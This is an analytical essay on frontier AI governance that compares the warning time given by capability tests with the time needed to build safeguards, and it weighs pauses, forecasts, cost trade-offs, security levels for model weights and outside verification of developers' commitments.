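Let W be the warning time, from a usable test result (the alert) to the threshold at which the model becomes dangerous, and let S be the time needed to finish the missing safeguard. If W is at least as long as S, testing is enough, because the developer can start work at the alert and be ready before the model reaches the threshold. If W is shorter, the developer has to either pause for the difference, S − W, or rely on a forecast to start work that much before the alert.

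Engineers make the same comparison for particle accelerators. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, adds up the time needed to detect a fault, evaluate it, send a signal, operate the protective device and bring the machine to a safe state. Engineers then compare the total with the time available before harm occurs, which varies with the type of harm. For example, stray particles from the beam can stop a magnet from superconducting before they damage any material. Some failures leave too little time to detect the fault, decide what to do and act, so the protection has to be in place already.

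Theft of a model's weights is a failure of that kind. Testing is enough for release, however, because the developer chooses the date. Comparing W and S therefore matters most for training, storage and internal use.

### From one day to three years

With a 4x interval between tests and a 6x buffer, a model that triggers the alert can still grow by 1.5x to almost 6x before reaching the threshold. That growth takes 67 to 298 days at 9x a year, or 42 to 184 days at 35x. If testing and deciding take 30 days, the warning time is between 12 and 268 days. These figures apply to growth between model generations. In the middle of the 100-day training run, even the earliest possible alert would leave about one day.

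Some safeguards can be put in place quickly. A developer that has already built classifiers to block help with weapons can switch them on in perhaps a day. Anthropic allowed six weeks for the improvements it wanted to make before its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

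New safeguards can take longer. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. It had only moderate confidence of succeeding by its target date, 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, after 229 days instead of the planned 316.

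Security against state attackers takes years. RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year US government program. Thiergart's *Security* (2025) gave an industry task force's target as three years and estimated that most leading companies were then between SL2 and SL3.

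The table compares these times with the longest and shortest warnings. Where the warning is too short, the table gives the shortfall in days, which the developer must make up by pausing or by having started early.

| Safeguard | Time needed | Shortfall with 268 days' warning | Shortfall with 12 days' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers already built | 1 day | none | none |
| Six weeks of improvements | 42 days | none | 30 days |
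| SL5, prepared in advance | 182 days | none | 170 days |
| New method for finding jailbreaks | 229 days | none | 217 days |
| SL5 from today's level | 1,095 days | 827 days | 1,083 days |

The third row comes from a later goal of the same task force. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. A company would do the slow work in advance, such as constructing suitable buildings, and follow the strictest rules, which are inconvenient day to day, only when it had to. It would then need one forecast, years ahead, to justify the preparation, and could use tests to decide when to activate SL5. Nevo argues that building the tools does not in itself slow AI development. But with little warning, even a prepared company would have to pause for almost six months.

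RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is already enough to build SL5 sites for running trained models, if their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Nevo would also use small prototype sites as emergency storage for models found after training to need this protection. Such sites would shorten S considerably for a finished model, but they would not protect a model during training, when its weights are in an ordinary data center.

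A warning time shorter than S does not prove danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, or that the developer may be able to delay deployment until more controls are ready. S should therefore include only the work still needed for the activity in question.

Pausing one training run may also gain less time than it seems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The developer gets six weeks to protect the delayed model, but if the developer needs more time before a later threshold, it has to slow its research too.

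### An illustrative cost comparison

Cost matters as well as time, because a developer that prepares for every conceivable threshold will waste money. In an invented example, preparing a safeguard early costs 10, pausing in the middle of a run to build it costs 15, and crossing the threshold unprotected costs 1,000. Tests catch 90 percent of crossings in time. When they don't, the developer suffers the harm and still has to pause.

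With a forecast gate, the developer pays 10 whether or not the model would have crossed. If it waits for tests, it pays nothing unless the model crosses, in which case the expected cost is

15 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 115.

Early preparation is therefore cheaper when the chance of crossing is greater than 10/115, or about 9 percent.

| Crossings that tests catch in time | Expected cost of a crossing | Prepare early above this chance |
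|---|---|---|
| None | 1,015 | 1% |
| 90% | 115 | 9% |
| 99% | 25 | 10/25, or 40% |
| All | 15 | 67% |

Better tests make early preparation less necessary. But even with perfect tests, a developer that is fairly sure it will need the safeguard has a reason to prepare early, because avoiding the pause saves money.

In the running example, the estimated threshold is 24 units. If that estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, the 9 percent rule lets the developer train to about 9 units without preparing, and the 40 percent rule allows about 20. If it is uncertain by a factor of 4, the limits are about 4 and 17 units, so good tests help most when a developer's forecasts are poor.

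Karnofsky's criteria for choosing thresholds include threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage. To convert the costs to dollars, let 1,000 stand for $100 billion, so that early preparation costs $1 billion and a pause costs $1.5 billion. But $1 billion is far too little for SL5, since Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centers cost tens of billions. A $20 billion program would cost 200 on this scale, more than the expected cost of a crossing even if one were certain, so no developer would build it to protect a single run. If ten runs shared it, each run's share would be 20 and the limit would be 17 percent, which favors the jointly funded facilities that Nevo proposes.

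The model leaves out competitors, who could change the result in either direction. If a rival overtakes a paused developer, the pause may cost 100 instead of 15, which lowers the limit from 9 to 5 percent. But if there is an even chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway, the developer's precautions prevent only half as much, and the limit rises to about 15 percent. The cost of pausing is also hard to estimate. Amodei calls Anthropic's delays costly, yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors won't always punish a pause.

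The model also treats tests and forecasts as independent, but they often aren't, because forecasters fit their curves to earlier test scores. Suppose the error that makes a forecast too low also reduces the chance of detecting a crossing from 90 to 50 percent. The expected cost of a crossing then rises to 515, so the developer should prepare whenever the chance of a crossing is above 2 percent. But it couldn't know this, because its forecast and tests would both look reassuring.

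The most serious omission is irreversible harm. Average cost makes sense for losses that a company can absorb and learn from over many runs, but it is a poor guide when one theft could put a dangerous model permanently in other hands, or when a disaster could kill many people. In high-risk cases, Barnett and Thiergart would not balance costs but would halt development unless the assumptions behind the tests and forecasts held with very high probability. This rule is defensible for the worst dangers, but Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so it would stop a great deal of work.

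### Combining forecasts with tests

The most practical combination is to use forecasts to decide when to start work on safeguards, and to use tests to decide whether training may continue. A mistaken forecast then leads to some early preparation instead of a stopped training run. RAND similarly recommends that companies needing several security levels within a few years begin the slowest measures while still completing the easier levels. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR policy director Painter (2025) observes that writing if-then policies has led companies to hire and spend more on safety and security than they otherwise would. Painter thinks this happens because executives realize that the work could one day delay their next model.

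The preparation has no deadline of its own, which is a weakness. A company can accept the forecast, announce a project and then understaff it, because its training runs can continue unaffected until a test raises the alert. It helps to publish target dates, as Anthropic did for its work on finding jailbreaks, but a company that misses one can choose another.

Forecasts can also set the testing schedule. Suppose the developer in the running example is uncertain about the threshold by a factor of 2 and tests each time the forecast chance of having crossed it rises by 5 percentage points. It would test at about 7.7, 9.9, 11.7 and 13.4 units. This concentrates testing where the forecast puts the most risk. But if the threshold is really at 6 units, the first test comes too late because of the error in the forecast. A fixed maximum step between tests, such as 4x, would at least ensure a test at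 4 units.

Developers can instead shorten the intervals between tests when scores show that a threshold is near. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends requiring reports on capabilities well below those that would trigger a pause. A developer could use that lower level to switch from tests at every 4x to tests at every 1.2x. If tests miss much of what the model can do, though, the switch will come late. Evaluation lag also limits how short the intervals can be. Effective compute grows by 1.2x in about 30 days at 9x a year, so a month-long evaluation would barely finish before the next one was due, and at 35x a year it wouldn't finish in time.

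Continuous monitoring may also provide a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that monitors a model for an internal structure that forms before an ability appears, and for early signs of improvement in the model's behavior. In its experiments, the ability appeared after 1.11 to 1.36 times as much training as the warning signal. If the signal came on day 30 of a 100-day run, the ability would follow between day 33 and day 41. That is enough time to pause the run or switch on existing classifiers, but not to build anything substantial. The paper has not established that the method works on leading models. A developer would also need to know which structure to monitor, and would have to calibrate the interval on repeated training runs, which would be very expensive at full scale.

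A developer could also pause automatically when results depart from the forecast. In the earlier example, the forecast scores were 29 at 4 units and 38 at 16 units, but the model scored 33 and 46. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer pauses whenever a score is more than 4 points from the forecast, about 5 percent of harmless results will trigger a pause, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent comparisons is 64 percent. A 6-point margin reduces the chance of at least one false alarm over those 20 comparisons to about 5 percent. With that margin, the developer would not pause for the 4-point error at 4 units but would pause for the 8-point error at 16 units, before the model reached the threshold at 24.

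An automatic rule prevents executives from dismissing a surprise as noise. But the developer can get around the rule by making a forecast so broad that no plausible result would fall outside it. To prevent this, reviewers would have to approve the width of the forecast range before training starts. The rule also can't catch a break in the trend that happens after the last test.

### Checking the trigger from outside

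Outsiders can check a test result by running the test again on the same model. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to that of employees, which should make such checks easier. A forecast is harder to verify because it depends on training plans and past runs that companies keep secret, and its accuracy becomes clear only after the new training run. Abaluck would protect those secrets by having the automated forecasters publish only probabilities and give sealed explanations to regulators, so the public would have to trust the regulators.

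The advantage of testing depends on the developer saying in advance which results would require it to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 25 percent for defining its thresholds in numbers. The paper found a precise figure only for the speed of AI research, and no indication of how Anthropic would measure it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that in mid-2025 only xAI's policy named its benchmarks, and even xAI hadn't decided which scores would trigger a response. If the threshold is vague, an outsider can reproduce the score and still be unable to tell whether the company should have stopped.

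It is also getting harder to use tests to show that a model is safe because it lacks an ability. Painter describes research tasks that METR designed to take experts eight hours. By early 2025, models were doing about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter suggests that future commitments might depend on incident reports or on how people use a model. Outsiders could verify this evidence too, but it would come later than test results.

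A company that wants to continue can dispute a forecast even more easily than a test. Barnett and Thiergart quote Sam Altman's 2023 remark that predicting a model's abilities before training is "like a fun guessing game". They would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, which outside experts would review. An unconvincing argument would then count against continuing. Abaluck suggests internal prediction markets in which employees must trade with money the company gives them. Executives would find it awkward to ignore a price set by their own engineers, although employees who own shares may not want a training run to stop.

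Regulators face a related choice between limiting the compute companies spend on AI research and blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. Lifland prefers compute limits and expects that deciding which models to block will unavoidably involve disputed judgment calls, though he agrees that the government should have the power to block them. An auditor can check compliance with a compute limit far more easily than the adequacy of safeguards. But a simple limit treats careful and careless companies alike, so Amodei is right about the incentive, provided the regulator can withstand pressure from a company that insists its safeguards are good enough.

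Waiting periods are even easier to verify, because an auditor only needs to identify the model and check two dates. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. For that use of a model, the wait would lengthen the shortest warning in the table from 12 days to between 72 and 102 days. That is enough time for six weeks of improvements but not for activating SL5.

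Fixed rules are easy to check but may turn out to be wrong. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) favors releasing imperfect commitments early and revising them often, as software companies do with products. Laws are much harder to revise, so Karnofsky suggests they could require things like outside audits and leave the details to companies. This is a sensible way to learn, but frequent revision also lets companies drop commitments that have become inconvenient, and the leading developers have already removed their numerical test intervals. An auditor should therefore be able to see the new rule and the evidence for changing it.

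### When rivals keep going

If a forecast leads only to preparing safeguards early, acting on it is easier than pausing while rivals continue, because the preparation takes money and staff but doesn't stop training. OpenAI's pause before Astra's release shows that a company will sometimes stop on its own, but OpenAI had just had a serious accident.

But Nevo points out that a company that prepares early by spending heavily on security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, while most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. The burden is greatest for small companies. Painter recalls hearing that a leading startup with 30 employees might have to move all of them to security work to meet the stricter requirements, which would effectively pause its AI development.

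In a 2024 passage quoted in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky warned that commitments might be too hard to enforce on all developers, so that only responsible ones would keep them. Painter recalls that METR's original proposal included an escape clause like the one in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and required a developer using it to tell the authorities that the risk was already intolerable. A developer could invoke such a clause based on either a test or a forecast. A test is better, because a demonstration of what a rival's model can already do is harder to dismiss as an excuse than a prediction of what it might do next year.

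A pause may also slow some of the rivals expected to benefit from it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This is a good reason to doubt that China would overtake a slower United States, at least while Chinese developers depend on American work. The argument is less useful to a single US company deciding whether to pause, since its closest competitors can train leading models without copying it.
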